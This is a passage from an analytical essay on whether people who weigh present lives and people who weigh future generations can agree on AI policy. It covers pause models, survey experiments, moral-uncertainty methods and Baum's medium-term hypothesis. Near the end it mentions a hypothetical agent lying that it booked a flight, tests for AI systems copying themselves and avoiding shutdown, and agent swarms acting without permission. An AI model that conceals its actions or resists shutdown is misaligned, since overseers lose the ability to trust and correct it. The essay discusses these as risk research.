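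He then describes a policy that can keep them if research is at least 69% as productive as his fitted rate. For a year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety work. Even at the lowest productivity that works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of its value over five years. If the government can be sure that research is at least as productive as the fitted rate, a policy with only seven and a half months of pure safety research also leaves an 8% risk and reduces customers' five-year loss to 4.1%.

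These figures rest on one group's judgments rather than on measurements, but if they were right, presentists and futurists should both support the delay. Even at a mortality of 2.5%, 200 million existing people would die during a year's delay, while cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would save more than five billion in expectation. Counting future people as well would strengthen the case for waiting.

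Gan is less sure than Bostrom that the pause should come late. If knowledge about today's systems stays useful for stronger ones, a 12-month safety pause works best at the start and reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. A later pause is clearly better only if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves and early knowledge also goes out of date. In one such case, the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

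Slowing down can also make things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, a company that develops AI more slowly spends longer with each dangerous system. Under that assumption, strict limits on the computing power used for development raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's example. Existing people would also wait longer for any cures, so presentists and futurists who believe safety research achieves nothing should both oppose the slowdown.

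## Does reflection bring the two sides closer?

Presentists and futurists can agree on a policy without changing their minds, for instance when a delay would protect both people alive now and later generations. Baum hoped that reflection would also change some minds. He wanted AI researchers to care how their work affects society, and suggested starting with near-term issues such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers readily see why these matter. Some of them would then think about the ethics behind their concern and come to care about later generations. He wrote that this is "precisely how many existing futurists came to be futurists".

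Baum offers no data for this. Even if he is right about how futurists came to their view, he is describing only the people whom reflection moved in that direction. His account leaves out anyone who thought hard about future generations and went back to working on biased software, so we can't infer from it how often reflection makes people futurists.

Reflection could also lead the other way, with both sides changing their minds and still disagreeing. The repugnant conclusion may make a futurist trust the total view less, and a presentist may be shaken to find that counting only existing people means ignoring the misery of everyone born later.

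Baum also suggests that researchers who get used to caring about the effects of near-term AI may go on caring as the systems become more powerful. Presentists would then work on transformative AI once it arrived, but without giving future people any more weight than before.

In a good test, researchers would recruit people from both camps and randomly assign some to study arguments from both sides. They would ask all participants, beforehand and again some months later, how they would trade present lives against later ones with the facts held fixed. Each existing study does part of this.

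### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* by asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was bigger. The study counted those who chose the gap between 80% dying and everyone dying as finding extinction uniquely bad.

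Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third added a short reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and the fourth described that future as free of war, crime and depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

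| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, which is some of the best evidence for Baum's suggestion. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them, so their first answers may not be their considered views.

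But the study reminded people of only one consideration, while reflection would involve all of them. Nobody in the study read that a person who is never conceived can't miss the life she would have had. If reading this had lowered the share again, the experiment would have shown mainly that people respond to whatever they have just read.

Describing a wonderful future also changes the facts people are judging. Someone who thinks extinction is worse when it prevents a better future may be applying the same values to new information.

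The researchers also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In both national samples, people who did better on the test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits the idea that careful thought leads towards futurism, but high scorers may differ from other people in many ways, and the study did not test whether making people more reflective would change their views.

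A person can find extinction uniquely bad without believing that possible people have interests. They might mainly regret the end of science and music. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% thought extinction would be bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked the same people whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, not far above the midpoint. People who said yes were only somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

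Caviola and three other researchers studied such questions more closely in the experiments reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share Narveson's neutrality about new lives. They cared about both the average and the total welfare of a population, and they gave more weight to the total when the researchers prompted them to reflect. This also gives Baum some support, since much of the futurist case rests on large totals. But people who prefer the larger total when they compare two imaginary populations may still refuse to let a million patients die for it.

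### Better sums, same priorities

People can agree that human extinction would be terrible without putting its prevention ahead of healthcare. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that how highly people prioritize prevention depends heavily on how they are asked. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. When other Americans ranked it against seven more familiar issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

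This was not because people thought extinction almost impossible. The median American put the chance of it within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But they said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction should come first.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these judgments. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. The comparison made the scale of extinction more obvious and lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet these participants were no more willing than the others to put extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education.

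In another experiment, some participants took a 10- to 15-minute course on expected value. Most got at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to answer the remaining questions using expected value. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the present issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the trained participants averaged −0.69, while people without the training averaged −0.68. But the course lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

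These results are some evidence against the idea that people become futurists once they understand the arithmetic. A quarter of an hour may be too short, and some participants may not have seen how to apply the lesson to extinction. But their priorities may also have rested on something other than arithmetic, such as a belief that people already suffering come first. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much participants cared about existing people, so we can't tell from the study how many were presentists.

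Speaking for future people may influence decisions more than calculating on their behalf. In a laboratory game that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues described in 2017, small groups chose between an option that paid them more and one that left more money for the next group. Groups chose the second option considerably more often when one member had to speak for later groups.

Kamijo's result suggests a practical reform, such as a seat for future generations on a committee that decides when to release an AI system. It is weaker evidence about values, because someone can argue well for future generations without coming to share their interests, as a lawyer can for a client. The next group was also going to play no matter which option the present group chose, and even someone who gives no weight to possible people can care about those who will exist anyway.

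### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people who were worried about AI argued at length with 11 sceptics. Both groups already held firm views. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

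The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and arguing online and by video. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours, and the median worried participant worked for 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this question and some related ones.

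| Question | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI thinks better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the worried group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments did not cause all of this change. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

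Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so little changed, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

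The groups' estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were much closer, but discussion didn't produce this agreement. Severe harm included the loss of half the world's population and very low average wellbeing, as well as extinction. Some of the apparent agreement may come from this broader definition.

Still, the long-range estimates show how people could have a moral disagreement that their forecasts don't reveal. A sceptic who thinks AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity by 2100, but has a 30% chance of doing severe harm within a thousand years, expects most of the danger to fall on people not yet born. Her forecast doesn't show how much weight she gives those people. She has little reason to act if she gives them none, but a strong reason if she counts them equally and something useful can be done this early.

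People who disagree widely about how likely a disaster is don't always disagree widely about policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of most people dying as to a 25% chance.

Discussion had achieved just as little in the institute's 2022 tournament, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

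Such projects may do better when the opponents can run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, found that about 34% reported some change of belief and 24% reported none. The other 41% or so gave more complicated answers, such as that both theories had developed a little. However, opponents who disagree about the chance of extinction by 2100 can't run an experiment to settle it.

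### Are the arguments about values at all?

*Why They Disagree* used language models to find where optimists and pessimists who were guests on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026 differed in their reasoning, including in premises they left unstated. Of the underlying disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values.

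The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, but Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control forever.

Values matter more in some debates than in others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs. They disagreed partly about whether the gains would spread, but also about what society owes to people who lose from a change that benefits most people. In the debate over AI companions, about a third of disagreements concerned values, such as whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person.

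*Why They Disagree* concludes that experts differ mostly over what will happen and how the world works, and cites the adversarial collaboration as further support. This is reasonable for optimists and pessimists, but we can learn much less from it about presentists and futurists, because both studies sorted people by their expectations about AI.

A presentist and a futurist can both call extinction unacceptable, even if one is thinking of eight billion deaths and the other of 100 trillion lost lives. A podcast guest who argues that machines can't escape human control doesn't need to say which loss he means. The models search for unstated premises that would complete an argument, and his is complete without one about future people. An interviewer would have to ask what he would give up to prevent extinction in order to uncover the moral disagreement.

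### Changed forecasts and changed values

People can become much more worried about AI without caring any more about later generations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already 93% and rose only to 96%.

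Newcomers accounted for much of the change. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The result may not apply to the wider public, because the participants had chosen to attend and were not compared with people who hadn't. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, but this too was a change in beliefs about AI and not necessarily in values.

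The difference affects how long an agreement lasts. Suppose a talk convinces a presentist who counts only existing people that a year's delay would save more of them than would die because of it. She joins the futurist in supporting the delay, but she will withdraw her support if next year's evidence lowers her estimate of the risk.

Researchers could look for a change in values by holding the facts fixed. They might ask people how many victims a disaster in 2150 would need to have before they would choose to prevent it rather than save a million patients today. In one version the disaster would kill people who were going to be born anyway, and in another it would stop the same number from being born. If reflection lowered someone's answer only in the first version, that person would have started to give more weight to later people, but not to possible people.

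No experiment appears to have tested whether reflection brings presentists and futurists closer on how much later people count, or whether it moves presentists more than futurists. The best evidence for Baum's idea is that some members of the public judge extinction more harshly, or care more about total welfare, when a researcher prompts them to think further. Discussion has changed newcomers' forecasts, at least briefly, but has hardly narrowed the gap between people who already disagreed. Coleman's experiments give another reason for caution, because changing how people reasoned about extinction did not change their priorities.

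### Acting under moral uncertainty

A person may reflect for years and still not know how much future people count. Suppose an official has to choose when to launch a superintelligent AI. In the model described earlier, waiting nine years is best for existing people, and waiting 39 years is best for humanity as a whole. The official is 99% sure that only existing people count and gives the total view a 1% chance of being right.

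The simplest approach is to follow the theory she finds most likely, so she would launch after nine years. But under the same rule, someone who was 51% sure of one theory would ignore the other 49%, which seems reckless when so much is at stake.

Many philosophers prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The official multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results. This works like expected value, except that the probabilities concern moral theories instead of events.

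With eight billion existing people and 100 trillion later ones, even a 1% chance that later people count is worth a trillion lives in the calculation, more than 100 times the number of people alive. The official should therefore launch after about 38 and a half years, less than a year before the date a convinced futurist would choose. If she thought the total view had only one chance in a thousand of being right, she would still wait about 33 years, the same as if she were certain that each later life counted for a thousandth of a present one.

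Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord proved a more general result in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017). As the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours what the total view and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who thinks these views unlikely. A population's total welfare can grow without limit as people are added, while its average welfare need not grow, so theories based on total welfare outweigh the rest when the population is large enough.

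This method doesn't always favour survival. Suppose 100 trillion people would live at level 1, with lives barely worth living. That adds 100 trillion units of value on the total view, but subtracts 100 trillion on a view that sets the critical level at 2. An official who found these views equally likely would get a sum of zero. On theories that count only the misery of possible people, a larger population also adds more misery to the sum. So the method can make the official care more about how good later lives would be than about how many there are.

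The calculation assumed that saving an existing person's life is equally valuable on both views, but different theories may not share a scale. The official could instead adjust the scales so that the gap in value between the best and worst launch dates, from now to year 39, is the same on each view. Her 1% doubt would then postpone the nine-year launch by about three weeks instead of 29 years.

A defender can reply that the original scale is the natural one, because both theories assign the same value to an existing person's life and differ only over who else counts. That seems right for these two theories, but it is much less clear how to compare either of them with a theory that gives patients a right to treatment that no number of later lives can outweigh.

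Another objection is that the method makes the official follow a theory she is almost certain is false. This resembles Pascal's mugging, with an unlikely moral theory in place of the stranger's unlikely promise. If she also gave a tiny probability to a theory on which the future had a million times more value, that theory would determine her choice instead. Someone who accepts expected value for ordinary risks may accept this too, but most people would feel that 99.9% confidence ought to count for more.

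### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The moral parliament, which Bostrom mentioned when he defended his paper on launch dates, avoids this kind of takeover. The official imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote.

If a simple majority decided every vote, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would never need to bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord therefore proposed in 2021 that the parliament hold a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives smaller groups of delegates something to offer in return for a compromise.

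Suppose first that presentists and futurists have equal numbers of seats. If they can't agree, a coin toss decides between their preferred dates. The table uses the same simplified model and adds a launch after 20 years as a possible compromise.

| Outcome | Chance that someone alive now reaches the good future | Chance that humanity reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 9 years | 64% | 79% |
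| Launch after 20 years | 57% | 91% |
| Launch after 39 years | 37% | 95% |
| Coin toss between 9 and 39 years | 50% | 87% |

Both groups do better with the 20-year launch than with the coin toss. The compromise gives futurists about three-quarters of what they would gain from waiting until year 39, while presentists lose about a quarter of what they would lose from that wait. This works because each group loses little when the launch moves slightly away from its preferred date.

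The official is 99% sure that only existing people count, so futurists get one seat in a hundred. Presentists would then accept a wait of at most about 11 years before launch, because a longer one would be worse for them than the lottery. Her small doubt has some effect here, but far less than under expected choiceworthiness, where it postpones the launch by 29 years.

The delegates could also trade across issues. Futurists would give up little by supporting spending to fix biased court software, so they might agree to it if presentists accepted a longer delay in return. Such deals let delegates on each side get more of what they care about most. They also give an advantage to delegates who care intensely about one issue and are willing to concede everything else.

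The parliament has its own difficulties. Its results depend on the voting rules and on how the delegates bargain, and philosophers have not agreed on either. A delegate who believes that patients have a right to treatment may refuse to trade that right for anything. And a futurist can complain that the parliament gives no extra seats to a theory on which 100 trillion lives are at stake, even though a cautious official should consider that sort of fact.

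The official may also be unsure which of these methods to use, and choosing between them raises the same problem again. But she can reject an immediate launch without solving it, because waiting nine years is better on both theories.

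## Could both sides care about the same middle period?

A presentist and a futurist who disagree about how much future people count may still find the same problems worth working on. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum looked for such problems in the years between today's AI and AI with human-level intelligence. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that AI and its social issues are important from both perspectives during some intermediate period, which would come soon enough to matter to presentists and late enough to matter to futurists.

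The middle period could also be what Baum calls a dead zone, which neither side cares about. Presentists might find it too hard to foresee, and futurists might find its AI too weak to matter.

### Six ways to define the medium term

Baum describes six scales on which AI can be near-term or long-term. On each of them, the medium term lies somewhere in between.

| Scale | Near-term AI | Long-term AI |
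|---|---|---|
| Date | Earliest | Latest |
| Feasibility | Developers can already build it | Hardest to build |
| Certainty | Clearly possible | Most speculative |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable |
| Impact on the society of its time | Mildest | Most extreme |
| Urgency | Most urgent | Least urgent |

Presentists tend to stress feasibility, certainty and urgency, while futurists tend to stress capability and impact. Baum therefore defines near-term AI by its feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed, and long-term AI by its capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything in between.

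These definitions depend on the technology rather than the date. The United States plans to keep flying B-52 bombers from the 1960s into the 2050s. If the air force fitted one with today's targeting software and never replaced that software, it would still be near-term AI in 2050. But human-level AI could arrive soon. If developers had a clear path to building it, it would be both near-term and long-term, and there would be no medium term.

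Other writers define the medium term differently. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead because of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Effects 5 to 15 years away might be both foreseeable and still possible to influence. Edward Parson and colleagues, whose work on the medium term Baum builds on, define it as a period, possibly endless, when AI makes many more decisions than it does now but people still control it to a substantial degree.

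### Two routes to a shared interest

The empirical form of the hypothesis is that presentists and futurists think the medium term is important, or would if they had the chance to reflect on it. The normative form is that they should think so, given what they already care about. Baum considers the empirical form more important in the end, because only real people can settle the dispute between the two sides. But he did not survey anyone, and he argued mainly for the normative form.

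AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) offers a little empirical support. The organisation works on present harms but says it takes mid-term and long-term risks seriously too. It objects that AGI and superintelligence get outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing. This is only one organisation's public position, and it is easier to state a concern than to change what the organisation works on.

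Baum sees two ways the hypothesis could be true. One is that AI technology develops continuously, so that AI much like today's also shapes human-level AI. Both sides would then have reason to study the same systems. For example, a method that stops a current AI agent from exceeding its instructions might also work on its much more capable successors.

The other reason both sides might care about the medium term is that some social issues continue through it. Presentists who worry about autonomous weapons ask whether the weapons can tell a soldier from a civilian. Baum thought near-term AI couldn't do this adequately but medium-term AI might, so those presentists should care about the medium term. The same weapons could contribute to an arms race towards human-level AI, which gives futurists a reason to care about them.

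Both routes become less likely the longer human-level AI takes to arrive, since more will probably change along the way. Baum says presentists are unlikely to take an interest in AGI if it is 500 years off. But a long wait doesn't guarantee a dead zone, because the field might need just one more breakthrough that takes many decades, while the techniques and social issues stay much as they are.

### Overlap or dead zone?

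Baum sketched two pairs of curves, one with an overlap and one with a dead zone. In both, presentist interest falls over time and futurist interest rises. He admitted there was "no particular basis" for their shape. The following example is just as arbitrary, but it shows how much depends on the arrival date.

Suppose human-level AI arrives in T years. In year t, presentist interest is e^(−t/10) and futurist interest is e^(−(T − t)/10). Each side cares about a year if its interest in that year is above 0.3. Because −10 × ln 0.3 is about 12, presentists care about roughly the next 12 years, and futurists about roughly the last 12 years before the AI arrives.

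| Human-level AI arrives in | Presentists care | Futurists care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Throughout | Throughout | Ten shared years |
| 20 years | Until year 12 | From year 8 | About four shared years |
| 50 years | Until year 12 | From year 38 | Dead zone of about 26 years |

Both sides care about some of the same years whenever T is below about 24. If each side cared about every year with an interest above 0.1, the limit would rise to 46 years, and the dead zone in the last row would shrink to about four years. Nobody knows which threshold, if any, describes real people.

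These curves describe presentists in Baum's sense, who prefer to work on existing or imminent AI. Someone who counts only existing people would have a much flatter curve. If 2.5% of existing people die each year, as Bostrom assumed, the share still alive after t years is about e^(−t/40), which stays above 0.3 for 48 years. This person and the futurist would both care about the same period of about ten years even if human-level AI took 50 years to arrive, since a child born today would then be 50. So a dead zone is mostly a problem for people who distrust long forecasts or like practical work, and much less of a problem for those who put existing people first.

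### When might long-term AI arrive?

In the surveys Baum cited in 2020, predicted dates for human-level AI spanned many decades. More recent forecasts are also far apart, partly because people are forecasting different things.

Two works published in April 2025 became reference points for this dispute. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, people from both sides published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do as well as they can, but faster and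 more cheaply. This is more demanding than Baum's definition of long-term AI. The table gives the expectations both sides reported in November 2025. Each date for strong AGI is a median, meaning the forecaster thinks strong AGI is about as likely to arrive before that year as after it.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | Strong AGI | 2033 |
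| Eli Lifland | Strong AGI | 2035 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People still do many jobs better than the best AI | For at least 50 years |

When *AI 2027* came out, the first three had medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031. They pushed those dates back by two to four years in about seven months, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts an earlier stage, in which AI starts improving itself in a repeating loop, within two to ten years. In September 2026, Amodei warned of something narrower still, that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A swarm of agents could do that without matching people at most jobs. By contrast, the typical sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project did not expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future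 until 2450.

On the first three forecasts, strong AGI arrives within ten years of the essay, so both sides in the worked example care about the whole period. Narayanan and Kapoor think human-level AI may be at least 50 years away, which would leave a long dead zone in the example. Whether both sides care about the same middle period therefore depends on the forecast, and forecasts are one of the main things presentists and futurists disagree about.

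Still, a futurist doesn't have to be sure of an early date. If human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in 10 years or in 50, and we average the two curves, the futurist's interest passes 0.3 after about five years. Both sides then care about the five years before the earlier date. Even a presentist who thinks the early date is absurd could care about those years, because they are close enough to matter anyway.

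If strong AGI arrives in 2035, more than 90% of the people alive in 2026 will probably still be alive, so its dangers matter even to someone who counts only existing people. As developers learn how to build it, it also starts to meet Baum's definition of near-term AI. The middle period then merges with the present, and presentists and futurists no longer need a separate period that both care about. But a presentist who doubts the 2035 date will still see the two periods as separate, and asking them to care about "the medium term" amounts to asking them to accept that date.

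### Governance that lasts

Baum tested his hypothesis in four areas and found the strongest support in governance, because institutions often outlive the problems they were designed for. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it acquired after the Second World War. In 2020 Canada and France were setting up an international partnership on AI, focused mainly on near-term issues such as privacy and the future of work. Baum thought it might last as long as the UN's climate panel, which dates from 1988, and might take up long-term AI issues if people who cared about them took part.

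This still seems right, but an institution can last without working well. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) discussed the European Union's AI Act before it became law. Under the act, the seriousness of a risk depends on the area in which people use the AI, so AI controlling a water supply needs extra care. Sætra and Danaher thought this approach was useful but not enough to capture every AI risk. An AI agent may write code, send emails and spend money for one customer in one afternoon, which makes it hard to assign to a single area.

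Baum says that the Security Council's permanent membership arguably no longer fits the world, and that governments can't agree on how to change it. An AI regulator set up now could have the same problem, so both sides should care as much about whether later governments can revise that choice as about the choice itself.

### Collective action and the calls to slow down

In the second area, Baum's verdict was unclear. AI developers face a collective action problem when each gains by cutting corners on safety to be first, though all would be better off if nobody did. He considered three kinds of solution. Governments could regulate, but he thought a powerful global regulator was very unlikely and that even a modest treaty might not be achievable. Companies that own chip factories could demand cooperation from their customers, but most of the benefit would go to other people. Developers could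 also organise themselves, as some had begun to do through the Partnership on AI, but those efforts were new.

By 2026 the problem was no longer hypothetical. Besides Amodei's call to slow down, Gan describes four options from the AI Futures Project:

- Pause improvements to the most advanced models and use all computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
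- Make companies do their AI research with models that are some months out of date, for example nine.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors enforce the cap.

These proposals show that people now take the problem seriously, but they don't show that anyone has solved it. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model was one company's decision, and it is far shorter than the year or two Amodei wanted.

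Baum's remark about hardware still holds. Chip factories are large, visible and hard to move, and Gan notes that outsiders can detect and monitor computing power. But governments now look more likely than chip makers to take advantage of these features.

The proposals also appeal to both sides. A cap of 1% risk a month would allow about 11% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean roughly 900 million expected deaths among people alive now. Someone who gives no weight to future people could reasonably complain that the cap is too loose.

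### Profits on the way to AGI

Baum left the third area, companies, for future research. He asked whether work towards AGI would make money before AGI existed, which he called "AGI profit–R&D synergy". If it did, companies would have a financial reason to continue it even when this was against the public interest.

Companies sell their most advanced models to customers, who use them for chatting, coding and much else. Revenue from one model can help pay for the next. More directly, a model that writes software for customers can also speed up AI research, because much of that research is software engineering. Kapoor and colleagues say that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly plan to automate their own research as fast as possible. So a coding assistant that worries presentists because of its effect on jobs may also help a company build the system that worries futurists. This is the continuous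 technology that Baum's first route requires, and it is probably the best evidence for his hypothesis to emerge since he proposed it.

It is also the outcome he feared. Gan's scenario assumes that a company left to itself gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and 45% to customers. These assumed figures illustrate the incentive to favor paying customers over future generations, since only the customers complain when the service is slow.

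Baum also worried that AI companies might spread doubt about the dangers of AI, as tobacco companies did about cancer. Amodei's call to slow down doesn't fit that pattern, but it also doesn't show that companies will put safety before revenue, because a leading company may gain from rules that hold back its rivals.

### Militaries and rival countries

Baum found some support in the fourth area too. Militaries fund AI research and plan decades ahead, and some of their analysts were already writing about AGI. He also thought militaries could push for safety, because they don't want weapons that behave unpredictably.

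But he expected this to depend on peace. When an interviewer asked Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research whether the country would go on opposing autonomous weapons, he replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" He was referring to the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The United States had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s, but changed its position immediately after the attack.

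The pacing proposals raise the same problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A defence minister who believes this will treat a long pause as a question of national security. So militaries matter to both sides, as Baum expected, but a close race makes them less likely to argue for caution.

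### Agents that exceed their instructions

Baum said little about medium-term technology because he isn't a computer scientist. AI agents, which carry out people's tasks with some independence, now connect presentist and futurist concerns more directly than any of his four areas.

Kapoor and colleagues wouldn't be very surprised if, even in 2029, an AI agent sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris and then lied that it had done so. A presentist would see this as a consumer problem and say the customer deserves a refund, while a futurist would see a small case of an AI system concealing what it did, which would be far more dangerous if the system ran a power grid. The swarm of agents that worried Amodei would be an extreme case of AI acting without permission. Both sides need reliable ways to limit what an agent can do, record what it does, and stop it when it goes too far.

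The remedies may not work on later systems, though. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls of this kind will help manage the effects of AI. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If that forecast is right, a presentist could reasonably be satisfied with a safeguard that a futurist considers temporary.

### Shared work

Baum's 2018 paper didn't need a middle period at all. It pointed out that some work helps with both near-term and long-term AI, so people can do it without deciding which is more important. Baum recommended three kinds:

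- **Social norms.** AI researchers would come to expect one another to care about the effects of their work, whatever kind of AI they build.
- **Technical research.** His example is a 2016 paper by Amodei and others on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm. Amodei said the problems mattered for near-term and long-term AI alike, and that people from both factions had praised the paper.
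- **Policy.** Lawyers and officials who learn about AI by dealing with today's problems will be better prepared for later ones.

Baum also proposed dividing the field differently, with "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, on one side and "intellectualists", who want to build it for its own sake, on the other. This would suit a presentist who works on biased software and a futurist who works on extinction, since both want engineers to take responsibility for what they build. But two societalists can still disagree completely about whether to delay AI by a year. Baum also mentions a general rule to choose whichever design benefits society more. The rule would still apply if the technology changed, but only because it leaves open who counts as society.

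In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) add that each side can use what the other produces. Present policies and research directions could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so futurists should pay attention to them. Presentists can use futurists' forecasting and contingency planning. For instance, a regulator writing rules for software that sorts job applications would benefit from a forecast of when AI agents will run whole interviews. Prunkl and Whittlestone make a similar point when they separate a system's capabilities from how long its effects last.

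### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a different reason for the two sides to work together. She describes an accumulative path to existential catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most discussions of existential risk instead assume a decisive event, such as a superintelligent machine suddenly taking over.

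Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Presentists already worry about early forms of all these problems. If she is right, futurists should worry about them too, and not only about machines that don't exist yet.

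This argument depends on how well courts, journalists and voters correct mistakes, which can determine whether the same yearly harm is tolerable or disastrous. Suppose AI does three units of damage to a society's institutions each year, and collapse becomes possible at 50 units. If people repair a tenth of the accumulated damage each year, it levels off at about 30 units and the society is safe. If they repair only a twentieth, the damage heads towards 60 units and passes 50 after about 35 years.

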